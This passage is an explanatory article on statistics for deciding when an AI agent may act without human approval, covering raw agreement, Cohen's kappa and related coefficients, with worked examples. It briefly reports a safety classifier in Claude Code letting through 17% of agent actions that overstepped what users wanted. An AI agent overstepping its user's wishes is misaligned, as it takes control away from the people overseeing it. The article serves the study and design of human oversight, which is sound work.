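# Measuring whether an AI agent's decisions match human decisions when one answer dominates

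## Autonomy gates and why raw agreement misleads

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as running a command, paying an invoice or refunding a customer. Many organisations start by having a person approve each action and later consider letting the agent act alone. Before they do, they often count how many of the agent's decisions match those of the people who decide now. This simple count is easy to misread, especially when nearly every case gets the same answer.

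Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is a case of this kind. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A program that approved every request without reading it would therefore match users' decisions 97% of the time, and would meet an organisation's requirement of 95% agreement.

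The prompts form a decision stream, a run of similar cases on which a person or an agent must choose an action. Refund requests and loan applications also form decision streams. The examples below use two actions, approve and block. Block is the rare one, and it includes refusing a case or sending it to a person. A trivial policy is a way of deciding that ignores the content of the case, such as always approving.

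A trivial policy's score depends entirely on the stream of decisions. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so a program that approved every plan would match them only 61% of the time. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%. The same program would thus have scored 61%, 93% or 97% without exercising any judgment.

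### What an autonomy gate controls

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice separate from capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run alone on simple, narrow work. Across their five levels, the user's role shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An autonomy gate is a rule that sets what evidence an agent must show before it may decide a class of cases without prior human approval. Passing the gate corresponds roughly to the user's move from approver to observer.

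*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) advise smaller companies to keep human approval at first and to automate standard cases only once their metrics are stable, while still sending exceptions to a person.

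A gate usually covers one class of cases at a time. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which a person approves every submission. Its designers might later let the agent resubmit a job by itself after a repair, but only with evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents each level of autonomy separately for each class of task once their scores meet a stated target, and withdrawing it automatically if later results decline.

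Evidence should therefore come before autonomy. The remaining question is what evidence to require, and agreement with human decisions is the obvious candidate.

### Collecting paired decisions

Organisations usually collect such evidence in shadow mode, where they run the agent on real cases and record its decisions without letting them take effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, places this stage after adversarial testing. People still decide every case, so each case yields a pair of actions, one from the human and one from the agent.

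People should give their answers before seeing the agent's. Otherwise, the paired answers will partly reflect how persuasive the agent was. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a British evaluation that used the same arrangement in hospitals. Radiologists and clinicians could not see the AI system's outputs, so the outputs did not influence patient care, and the evaluators reviewed them afterwards.

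Recorded pairs work best when the decision comes at the end of a case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for judging whether an agent is fit to deploy, points out that saved runs are enough to test a rule for accepting or escalating finished work, such as a completed refund request. Where a human intervention would change what the agent does next, as when someone interrupts a programming session halfway through, the evaluator has to run or simulate the case again under the new rule.

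### The two-by-two table

With two possible actions, the agent's and human's choices can pair in four ways, so a two-by-two table shows the whole comparison. The rows give the agent's action and the columns give the human's.

| | Human blocks | Human approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks | a | b | a + b |
| Agent approves | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

Cells *a* and *d* count the agreements. Cell *b* counts the agent's stops that the human considered needless, and cell *c* counts the cases that the human stopped but the agent would have let through. The row totals show how often the agent uses each action, and the column totals do the same for the human.

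Two quantities come straight from the table. The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of cases in which the human takes a given action; for blocking it is (a + c)/N. Raw agreement, written p_o, is the share of cases in which agent and human choose the same action:

p_o = (a + d)/N

In an invented example, the human blocks 50 of 1,000 cases and approves the other 950, so the base rate for blocking is 5%. Three agents decide the same cases in shadow mode.

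Agent A always approves.

| Agent A | Human blocks | Human approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent approves | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Agent B blocks 40 of the 50 cases the human blocked, along with 40 that the human approved.

| Agent B | Human blocks | Human approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent approves | 10 | 910 | 920 |
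| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Agent C blocks 10 of the 50, along with 10 that the human approved.

| Agent C | Human blocks | Human approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent approves | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 95% for all three agents, calculated as (0 + 950)/1,000 for Agent A, (40 + 910)/1,000 for Agent B and (10 + 940)/1,000 for Agent C. But if the agents had been deciding alone, Agent A would have let through all 50 cases that a person would have stopped, Agent B would have let through 10, and Agent C 40.

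The tie has a simple cause. Start from always approving, which agrees with the human on 950 cases. Every block that the human shares adds one agreement, and every block that the human does not share takes one away. So on this stream

p_o = (950 + a − b)/1,000

and any agent whose shared and needless blocks are equal in number lands on 95%. An agent that caught all 50 cases at the price of 50 needless stops would land there too. To beat the trivial policy on raw agreement, an agent must have the human on its side in more than half of its blocks. That standard amounts to a judgement that a missed block and a needless one do equal harm, which few organisations would accept if someone put it to them in those words.

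### An old mistake

The problem dates back to at least 1884, as Stephenson (2000) recounts in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*. Sergeant John Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 US regions east of the Rocky Mountains, and announced that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Of 2,803 forecasts, 28 correctly predicted a tornado, 2,680 correctly predicted none, 72 predicted a tornado that did not come, and 23 missed one that did. That same year, a critic named Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

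Finley's forecasts contained real information. He gave warning of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, whereas Stephenson calculates that the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about two. He still scored lower on raw agreement than a policy of never forecasting a tornado, because his 72 false alarms against 28 hits left him 44 correct answers behind. Choosing between them by raw agreement would therefore have meant replacing a forecaster of some skill with a policy that gave no warnings.

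Medical regulators faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 572 subjects and two new tests, each compared with an existing one. Both new tests agree with the existing test on 96.5% of subjects. But one is positive for only 40 of the 59 subjects who tested positive on the existing test (67.8%), while the other is positive for 40 of 41 (97.6%). The FDA therefore discourages using overall agreement alone and recommends publishing the full table, with separate agreement figures for positives and negatives.

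### Can a stricter threshold rescue raw agreement?

Raising the raw agreement threshold would partly address the problem. In this stream, a person blocks 50 of 1,000 decisions, so an agent that always approves scores 95%. If the gate requires 98%, the agent can differ from the person on at most 20 decisions, so it must catch at least 30 of the 50 blocks. A threshold above the score for always approving therefore guarantees some ability to pick out the cases a person would stop.

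The guarantee is loose, though, and the threshold can reject the better agent. An agent that misses 20 of the 50 blocked cases and never stops a case needlessly scores exactly 98% and passes, while one that catches all 50 but needlessly stops 25 others scores 97.5% and fails. If the blocked cases are fraudulent payments and a needless stop takes two minutes of a clerk's time, the gate has passed the worse agent. The threshold also has to change with the base rate. On a stream like Claude Code's permission prompts, a 97% threshold would guarantee nothing.

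*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) describes a gate whose threshold is not set against the base rate. The system runs in shadow mode beside people who decide without seeing its answers. The gate labels every disagreement as a task that requires a human, and the system passes if the remaining share of decisions reaches a target, with a suggested value of 0.8. That share is raw agreement, so Agent A would pass with 0.95. Agent A could also pass the earlier offline stage, which measures the share of decisions the system makes with confidence above some cut-off, because a program can approve everything with full confidence.

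In Mairittha and colleagues' case study, a system passed the gate with a score of 0.85. The score is hard to interpret because they give no base rate for the decisions. If people chose the common action 60% of the time, 0.85 shows that the system was responding to something in the cases, but if they chose it 90% of the time, always choosing that action would have done better.

An autonomy gate should measure both whether the agent recognises the cases a person would stop and how many needless stops it makes. These can vary independently, so one percentage cannot show both. When Anthropic tested the classifier that stands in for the user in Claude Code's auto mode, it reported two error rates, measured on separate datasets. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

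### Agreement, correctness and permission to act

Even a full table shows only whether two judges agree, not whether the agent is right or whether it is safe to let the agent act. People tend to confuse these three questions.

Agreement with a human does not show that an agent is correct, because the human may be wrong. In a worked example from the FDA, a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 subjects, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. A new test that is better than the old one will also disagree with it wherever the old one errs, and these improvements are counted as faults. Similarly, some of Agent B's 40 "needless" stops could be cases that the human should have stopped. This is a practical concern for permission prompts, because Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex, and most of the paid testers in its own experiment approved a planted dangerous command.

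An agent that is usually right is not necessarily safe to leave alone. Chatrath and colleagues argue that whether an agent with 80% accuracy is ready depends on whether someone can find the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on how much work that review takes. They tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule for each system that accepted some of its verdicts and passed the rest to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts correct and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a combined reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, about a third more than the 29.6% Sonnet 5 needed.

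Safety also depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it, which counts of errors don't measure. Ten missed blocks among refund requests might cost a few hundred pounds, while ten among commands that delete production databases could put a company out of business. It depends too on what the agent would replace. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully check every action.

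## Calculating Cohen's kappa and reading the result

Agents A, B and C all reach 95% raw agreement, and Agent A gets there without looking at a single case. One repair is to work out how much agreement an agent would get from its habits alone, subtract that, and score it on what remains. The idea is old. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter on the subject, traces it back to Benini in 1901. The version in widest use is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

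kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is raw agreement and p_e is chance agreement, which is what would arise without any shared judgement. Nearly all the debate about kappa concerns p_e. The top of the fraction is the agreement the two parties reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every case and 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

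### Shuffling the agent's decisions

Suppose someone randomly shuffles Agent B's 1,000 decisions (80 blocks and 920 approvals) among the cases and leaves the human's decisions unchanged. Agent B still blocks 8% of cases, but its decisions no longer depend on what the cases contain.

Of the 50 cases the human blocked, 8% now receive a block from the agent, which is 4 on average. Of the 950 the human approved, 92% receive an approval, which is 874. The shuffled agent therefore agrees with the human on 878 cases out of 1,000, and p_e is 0.878. In general, if the agent blocks a share g of cases and the human blocks a share h,

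p_e = gh + (1 − g)(1 − h)

The first term is the share of cases that both would block after a shuffle, and the second is the share that both would approve.

Agent B agreed with the humans on 950 cases, 72 more than the shuffle gives. Perfect agreement would be 122 more than the shuffle gives, so Agent B's kappa is 72/122, or 0.59.

| | Cases blocked | p_o | p_e | p_o − p_e | 1 − p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
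| Agent A | 0 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Agent B | 80 | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.072 | 0.122 | 0.59 |
| Agent C | 20 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.26 |

Agent A's 1,000 cards are identical, so shuffling them does not change its agreement, and all of that agreement is chance agreement. The three agents have different kappa values, although raw agreement did not distinguish them.

Kappa can also fall below zero. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, use the same 95/5 split as the running example to show this. Two people who each use the common label 95% of the time would agree by chance on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. An agent that blocked 50 of the 1,000 cases, none of which the human blocked, would agree with the human 90% of the time and have a kappa of −0.05.

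The same calculation gives a much higher kappa when the answers divide more evenly. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reports on 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who said whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 86 children, or 91.5%, which is lower than the raw agreement of any of the three agents. But roughly two thirds of the children said yes each time, so p_e is only 0.57 and kappa is 0.80. Kappa depends heavily on the base rate, which the next section covers.

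A kappa of 0.59 does not mean that Agent B judged 59% of cases well, or that 878 of its 950 agreements were luck. Cohen described kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration", but AgreeStat objects that nobody can remove the chance agreements, because nothing in the table identifies them. The formula for p_e gives a true probability of agreement only if the two parties' decisions are statistically independent, which they are not when both parties read the cases.

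This is a good objection to Cohen's description. It matters less if p_e is treated as the score of a hypothetical agent that blocks as often as the real one but picks its cases at random. Kappa then measures how far the real agent has moved from that score towards perfect agreement. That is a reasonable thing to measure for an autonomy gate, though values in the middle of the scale still have little meaning. Warrens (2013), in *A Comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Agreement Coefficients by Corrado Gini*, likewise objects that only zero and the maximum have a clear interpretation for kappa and three similar coefficients.

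### Constant policies score exactly zero

An agent that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, as long as the human blocks at least one case. For this agent, g = 0. It agrees with the human on exactly the cases the human approves, so p_o = 1 − h. Chance agreement is p_e = 0 × h + 1 × (1 − h), which is also 1 − h. The top of the fraction is therefore 0, and the bottom is h, which is above zero because the human blocks at least one case.

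An agent that blocks everything has g = 1. It agrees with the human only when the human blocks, so p_o = h, and p_e = h as well. Kappa is 0/(1 − h), which is again 0 if the human approves anything.

A trivial policy has a kappa of 0 on average, whatever the base rate. A program that always approved would have raw agreement of 97% on Claude Code's permission prompts and 61% on its proposed plans, but a kappa of 0 on both. A trivial policy that varies its answers, such as blocking every twentieth case, may score slightly above or below 0 by chance on a particular set of cases, which is one reason a gate needs a confidence interval as well as a score.

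If the human and the agent both approve every case, p_o and p_e are both 1 and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. This can easily happen in small batches: if humans block 5% of cases, about 8% of 50-case batches will contain no human block. Kappa is then undefined if the agent also blocks nothing, and 0 if it blocks a single case. Neither result shows whether the agent would recognise a case that a person would block, because the batch contained none. A sensible gate would combine such a batch with later ones until there are enough human blocks to assess this.

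### Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa has close relatives that keep its general form and change how p_e is calculated. Scott's pi, which is five years older, uses one block rate for both parties. In terms of the cards, someone combines the agent's 1,000 decisions with the human's 1,000 and deals both parties' decisions from the same pile. If q is the average of g and h,

p_e = q² + (1 − q)²

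Agent B and the human together blocked 130 times in 2,000 decisions, so q is 0.065, p_e is 0.8785 and pi is 0.589. Scott's p_e exceeds Cohen's by (g − h)²/2, so pi is never higher than kappa, as Artstein and Poesio point out. The two are equal when the agent and the human block equally often.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, again with pooled totals. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two observers and two categories, which in the notation of the two-by-two table is

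alpha = 1 − (2N − 1)(b + c)/(n_block × n_approve)

Here n_block and n_approve are the total numbers of block and approve decisions across both parties. For Agent B, the value is 1 − (1,999 × 50)/(130 × 1,870), or 0.589.

| | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | −0.026 | −0.025 |
| Agent B | 0.590 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Agent C | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

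Pi and alpha differ here only in alpha's correction for small samples, which shrinks as the number of cases grows and is negligible at a thousand. AgreeStat describes the correction as almost insignificant once there are ten subjects, which slightly understates its effect. In Krippendorff's own ten-case example, two observers agree on six cases, and alpha is 0.095 while Scott's pi is 0.048.

The row for Agent A matters more for a gate. Under pi and alpha, a policy of always approving scores below zero, by an amount that depends on the base rate. The shortfall is trivial at Agent A's 5%, but on a stream where people reject 39% of proposals, as with Claude Code's plans, always approving would have a pi of −0.24. Some statisticians prefer this behaviour. They argue that parties who block at different rates are already disagreeing, and that Cohen's p_e keeps part of that difference from lowering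 the score. Artstein and Poesio say the choice depends on what "chance" should mean, since pi concerns two arbitrary judges and kappa concerns the two who produced the data. Kappa is slightly better for a gate, because a gate compares one particular agent with the people it would replace, and because it helps to have trivial policies score a fixed zero.

Alpha is more useful when several reviewers share the work and none sees every case. Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers and twelve items, where 7 of the 48 possible judgements are missing. One item has only one judgement, so he drops it because there is nothing to compare it with, and calculates alpha from the other 40.

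Calculating alpha for the whole group, with the agent as one more reviewer, gives a badly misleading result, because only pairs of one human and the agent are relevant to whether the agent is ready. Suppose three reviewers agree perfectly on all 1,000 cases, blocking 50, and Agent A joins them. Alpha for all four is 0.65, because half of the pairs it compares are pairs of humans.

The coefficients' names can also mislead. Fleiss's kappa, a popular coefficient for three or more raters, generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio describe years of confusion caused by the name. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, equates alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa, but alpha nearly matches pi instead. The differences are usually small, but they can decide whether a result passes or fails. Artstein and Poesio cite work by Di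 Eugenio and Glass in which the choice between individual and pooled totals put reliability on different sides of 0.67, a common threshold in their field. A gate that requires "a kappa of 0.67" should therefore specify the formula.

### Weighted kappa for more than two actions

In the running example, "block" covers both refusing a case and sending it to a person. An organisation may want to record these as separate decisions, but ordinary kappa would then count all disagreements equally, even though some are worse than others. For example, a customer is annoyed if the agent refuses a refund that the human would have escalated, but the organisation loses money if the agent approves a refund that the human would have refused.

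In 1968 Cohen published a weighted version of kappa. The analyst gives each pair of actions a weight, from 0 for a match up to 1 for the worst mismatch. Weighted kappa is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average weight across the actual cases and D_e is the average weight expected if the agent's decisions were randomly shuffled among the cases.

| | Human approves | Human escalates | Human refuses | Total |
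|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 76 | 5 | 1 | 82 |
| Agent escalates | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Agent refuses | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 12 | 8 | 100 |

The agent's and the human's decisions are one step apart in 12 cases (approve against escalate, or escalate against refuse) and two steps apart in 2 (approve against refuse). Randomly shuffling the decisions across cases would put them one step apart in 21.12 cases on average and two steps apart in 11.36.

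If every mismatch has a weight of 1, the calculation gives ordinary kappa, which is 1 − 14/32.48 = 0.57. Under linear weights, a one-step mismatch counts 0.5 and a two-step mismatch counts 1. D_o is then (12 × 0.5 + 2)/100 = 0.08, D_e is (21.12 × 0.5 + 11.36)/100 = 0.219, and weighted kappa is 0.64. Under quadratic weights, the other common scheme, a one-step mismatch counts 0.25, and weighted kappa rises to 0.70.

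The same hundred decisions can score 0.57, 0.64 or 0.70, depending on how disagreements are weighted. With a pass mark of 0.6, whether the agent passes would depend on a software setting. Linear and quadratic weights come from the assumption that the three actions are equally spaced along a line, not from anything about refunds, and for many streams that assumption is wrong. If escalating and refusing both keep the money safe until someone can look again, a mismatch between them might deserve a weight near 0. A weight of exactly 0 merges the two into a single "block" category, and kappa is then 0.68.

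The organisation should therefore have a reason for its weights, preferably one based on costs, and write it down before seeing the agent's results. It might give a weight of 1 to approving a refund that a person would refuse, because that loses the whole amount, and 0.2 to refusing one that a person would approve, because the customer can appeal. Artstein and Poesio note that Cohen did not require the weights to be symmetric, so his formula permits this. They also warn that freely chosen weights make the resulting values harder to interpret, as the refund table shows.

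### The highest kappa an agent can reach

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two parties block equally often. Agent B blocks 80 cases and the human blocks 50, so at least 30 of the agent's blocks must be disagreements, however well it chooses them. More generally, raw agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the gap between the two block rates. For Agent B that limit is 0.97, and the highest kappa it could have reached is

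(0.97 − 0.878)/(1 − 0.878) = 0.75

Agent C blocks only 20 cases, so its kappa would have been only 0.56 even if the human had blocked all 20. Agent A's maximum kappa is 0.

The ceiling on kappa can also apply when actions are not rare. In an example from Cohen's 1960 article, which Warrens reproduces, 200 pairs of parents chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49. Because fathers and mothers used the descriptions at different rates, it could not have exceeded 0.83.

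Some analysts divide kappa by its maximum to show how well an agent did given how often it blocked. This ratio is 0.78 for Agent B and 0.47 for Agent C. It is somewhat useful for diagnosing disagreement. If kappa is well below its maximum, the agent is choosing the wrong cases to block. If kappa is close to a low maximum, the agent is blocking too often or too rarely, which a change of threshold might fix.

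The ratio of kappa to its maximum would be a very poor measure to use in a gate, because it doesn't penalize any difference in how often the agent and the human block. If the human blocks 50 of 1,000 cases and the agent blocks only one case, correctly, kappa is 0.04. The maximum for an agent that blocks one case is also 0.04, so the ratio is 1, even though a gate has to catch agents that almost never block.

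The ceiling affects how high to set a pass mark. An organisation that wants a cautious agent, one that stops more cases than people do, can't expect a kappa near 1. If it requires 0.8, an agent with Agent B's block rate will fail even if it catches all 50 cases that a person would stop.

### Labels for kappa values

People who have calculated a kappa naturally want to know whether it is good, and most of them turn to the same table. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, attached these labels:

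| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0 | Poor |

Agent B's agreement with the human is "moderate" on this scale and Agent C's is "fair". Agent A, which never reads a case, has "slight" agreement.

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as an aid to discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, used patient records to grade each patient on a four-point scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They gave the same grade to 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, and the kappas work out to about 0.21 and 0.30. The example did not address how high kappa should be before someone acts on it.

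The labels have nonetheless spread to other fields. Researchers who assess software development processes had been interpreting their kappas using benchmarks from social science and medicine. *Benchmarking Kappa* questioned whether these applied to software process assessment and developed a benchmark from that field. James notes that the usual thresholds are not universally accepted, and cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and would compare a result with the result of repeating the same exercise.

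These labels are particularly unsuitable for an autonomy gate because a small change in performance can change the label. Agent B's kappa is 0.59. If it had caught 42 of the 50 cases instead of 40, with the same 40 needless stops, its kappa would have been 0.61 and its label "substantial". Catching two more cases is an improvement, but it hardly justifies removing supervision.

More seriously, agents with the same label can make errors with very different consequences. Suppose one agent catches only 23 of the 50 cases a person would stop and makes no needless stops, while another catches all 50 but makes 55 needless stops. Both have a kappa of 0.62, which is labelled "substantial". If the cases are commands that might delete a production database, the first agent lets 27 of them run, while with the second, someone spends an hour or two on extra checking. No kappa cut-off can separate these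 agents, whether it comes from Landis and Koch or the organisation sets its own, so a gate that uses kappa also needs a separate limit on missed stops.

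## Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Agent B agrees with the human more often than the Derbyshire schoolchildren agreed with their own earlier answers about smoking, yet its kappa is much lower. Statisticians have argued since at least 1979 about whether this makes kappa a bad measure. The argument matters for an autonomy gate because the same agent can pass a fixed kappa cut-off on one decision stream and fail it on another.

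### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that two pairs of raters can agree equally often and still have very different kappas. Each row below covers 100 cases on which two raters answered yes or no.

| | Both yes | Only first rater yes | Only second rater yes | Both no | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even answers | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
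| Mostly yes | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Both pairs of raters agree on 85 cases and disagree on 15. When answers are evenly split, randomly shuffling them would produce about 50 disagreements, 35 more than the raters had. When both raters mostly say yes, shuffling would produce only 22, which is 7 more than they had. The 15 disagreements are therefore 30% of the number expected by chance in the first row and 68% in the second.

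The second paradox concerns how often each rater uses each answer.

| | Both yes | Only first rater yes | Only second rater yes | Both no | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar totals | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Different totals | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

In the upper row, the raters say yes 60 and 70 times. In the lower row, they say yes 60 and 30 times, so one leans towards yes and the other towards no. Gwet (2002) argues in *Inter-Rater Reliability* that most researchers would expect the raters with similar totals to get a higher reliability score, but their kappa is half that of the other pair.

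### The prevalence index and the bias index

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin explained both paradoxes with one equation in 1993. It uses two indices, which in the letters of the two-by-two table are

PI = (a − d)/N and BI = (b − c)/N

The prevalence index (PI) measures how much one answer dominates across both parties. It is 0 when the two answers are equally common and approaches 1 or −1 as one becomes more dominant. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two parties' rates of using the first answer.

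If the agent blocks a share g of cases and the human a share h, then PI = g + h − 1 and BI = g − h. Substituting these into Cohen's formula for chance agreement gives

p_e = (1 + PI² − BI²)/2

and kappa becomes

kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²)/(1 − PI² + BI²)

PABAK is 2p_o − 1, which is raw agreement rescaled so that 50% scores 0. Some researchers use it as a coefficient in its own right. For the mostly-yes raters, PABAK is 0.70, PI is 0.75 and BI is 0.05. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.5625 + 0.0025 = 0.14 and the denominator is 1 − 0.5625 + 0.0025 = 0.44, so kappa is 0.14/0.44 = 0.32, as before.

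Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* uses the equation to show that, at any fixed level of raw agreement below 100%, kappa falls as PI moves away from zero and rises as BI moves away from zero. The effect of PI produces the first paradox, in which kappa is low even though agreement is high.

The second paradox involves both indices. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's two tables, the raters with similar totals have a PI of 0.30 and a BI of −0.10, while those with different totals have a PI of −0.10 and a BI of 0.30. If both indices were 0.10 in size, kappa would be 0.20, so roughly half of the rise from 0.13 to 0.26 comes from a more even mix of answers and the rest from the larger gap between the raters' totals.

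Mild imbalance lowers kappa only slightly because the equation squares PI. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page, gives an example of raters who agree 90% of the time. Their kappa is 0.80 when shared yeses and shared noes are equally common, and 0.76 when one outnumbers the other by 2.6 to 1. Agent B and the human share 910 approvals and 40 blocks, a ratio of nearly 23 to 1. Their PI is −0.87 and their kappa is 0.59, whereas the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.90 on an evenly divided stream.

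BI has almost no effect on kappa in a stream like this one. For Agent B, BI is 0.03 and its square is 0.0009. Setting BI to zero turns kappa into Scott's pi, and the two are almost equal for Agent B. The second paradox can matter when two parties' block rates differ by tens of percentage points, but an organisation would notice a gap that large without calculating a coefficient.

The name "prevalence index" is slightly misleading, because the index depends on the agent's block rate as well as the human's. Agents A, B and C decide the same cases, but their PIs are −0.95, −0.87 and −0.93. An agent that rarely blocks has a more extreme PI, so removing PI from the equation to "adjust for prevalence" also removes the penalty for approving too much. PABAK, which leaves out both indices, is 0.90 for all three agents.

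### The same agent on three streams

Suppose an agent blocks 80% of the cases that the human blocks (its catch rate) and 4% of the cases that the human approves (its false-block rate). An organisation tries it on three streams of 10,000 cases each.

| Human blocks | Shared blocks | Needless blocks | Missed blocks | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 1,600 | 320 | 400 | 92.8% | 0.77 |
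| 5% of cases | 400 | 380 | 100 | 95.2% | 0.60 |
| 1% of cases | 80 | 396 | 20 | 95.8% | 0.27 |

Across these streams, raw agreement goes up as kappa goes down. A gate that requires a kappa of 0.6 would pass the agent easily on the first stream, barely pass it on the second, and reject it on the third. Two more needless blocks in 10,000 cases would make the agent fail on the second stream too.

The cut-off can also favour a worse agent. An agent that catches only 60% of the human's blocks, with the same 4% false-block rate, has a kappa of 0.62 on the first stream, so it passes despite missing 800 of the 2,000 cases that a person would have blocked. The better agent, at its present catch rate, would have to cut its false-block rate from 4% to about 0.85% to reach 0.6 on the third stream.

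Base rates differ this much in practice. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its permission prompts, so the agent in the table would have a kappa of about 0.78 on the plans and 0.50 on the prompts.

Writing s for the catch rate and f for the false-block rate shows where the fall comes from:

kappa = 2h(1 − h)(s − f)/[g(1 − h) + h(1 − g)]

The difference s − f measures how well the agent separates the two kinds of case, and it is 0.76 on all three streams. As h shrinks, the numerator shrinks towards zero but the denominator does not, because the agent keeps blocking about 4% of the ordinary cases however rare the bad ones become. On the third stream, needless blocks outnumber shared ones by almost five to one.

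### When error rates change with the stream

The calculation assumes that the agent's error rates are the same in every stream. But streams with different base rates usually contain different kinds of cases, so the error rates may differ too.

Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, found this in a study of 370 substance users at eight clinical sites. They compared diagnoses made under the third and fourth editions of the American psychiatric manual, first for everyone and then for progressively narrower groups. The results for opiate dependence were:

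| Group | Diagnosed under the fourth edition | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 16% | 0.90 |
| People who had used opiates at least six times | 46% | 0.84 |
| People who met at least one criterion for dependence | 66% | 0.73 |

Moving from 16% to 46% makes the answers much more evenly split, which should have raised kappa if nothing else had changed. But the full group included people with little or no history of opiate use, who were easy to classify as not dependent under either edition. Without them, the two editions agreed less on who was not dependent. Of the people classified as not dependent under the newer edition, 97% were also classified that way under the older one in the full group, but only 73% were in the narrowest group. Of those diagnosed as dependent under the newer edition, 97% were also diagnosed under the older one in each group.

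The same thing can happen to an agent. Suppose 19,000 plainly harmless cases, all approved by both the agent and the human, are added to 1,000 cases from the stream where the human blocks 20%. The base rate drops from 20% to 1%, but kappa rises from 0.77 to 0.81. The agent's false-block rate falls from 4% to less than 0.2% because it approves all the added cases.

A low base rate therefore does not by itself lower kappa. *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) models how raters settle unclear cases and similarly finds no formal reason why kappa must be small when a condition is very rare or very common. Kappa falls when warranted blocks become rare but needless ones do not. To know which situation it faces, an organisation has to measure the agent's false-block rate on the stream where the agent will work, since a rate measured elsewhere may not apply there.

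### Are the paradoxes defects?

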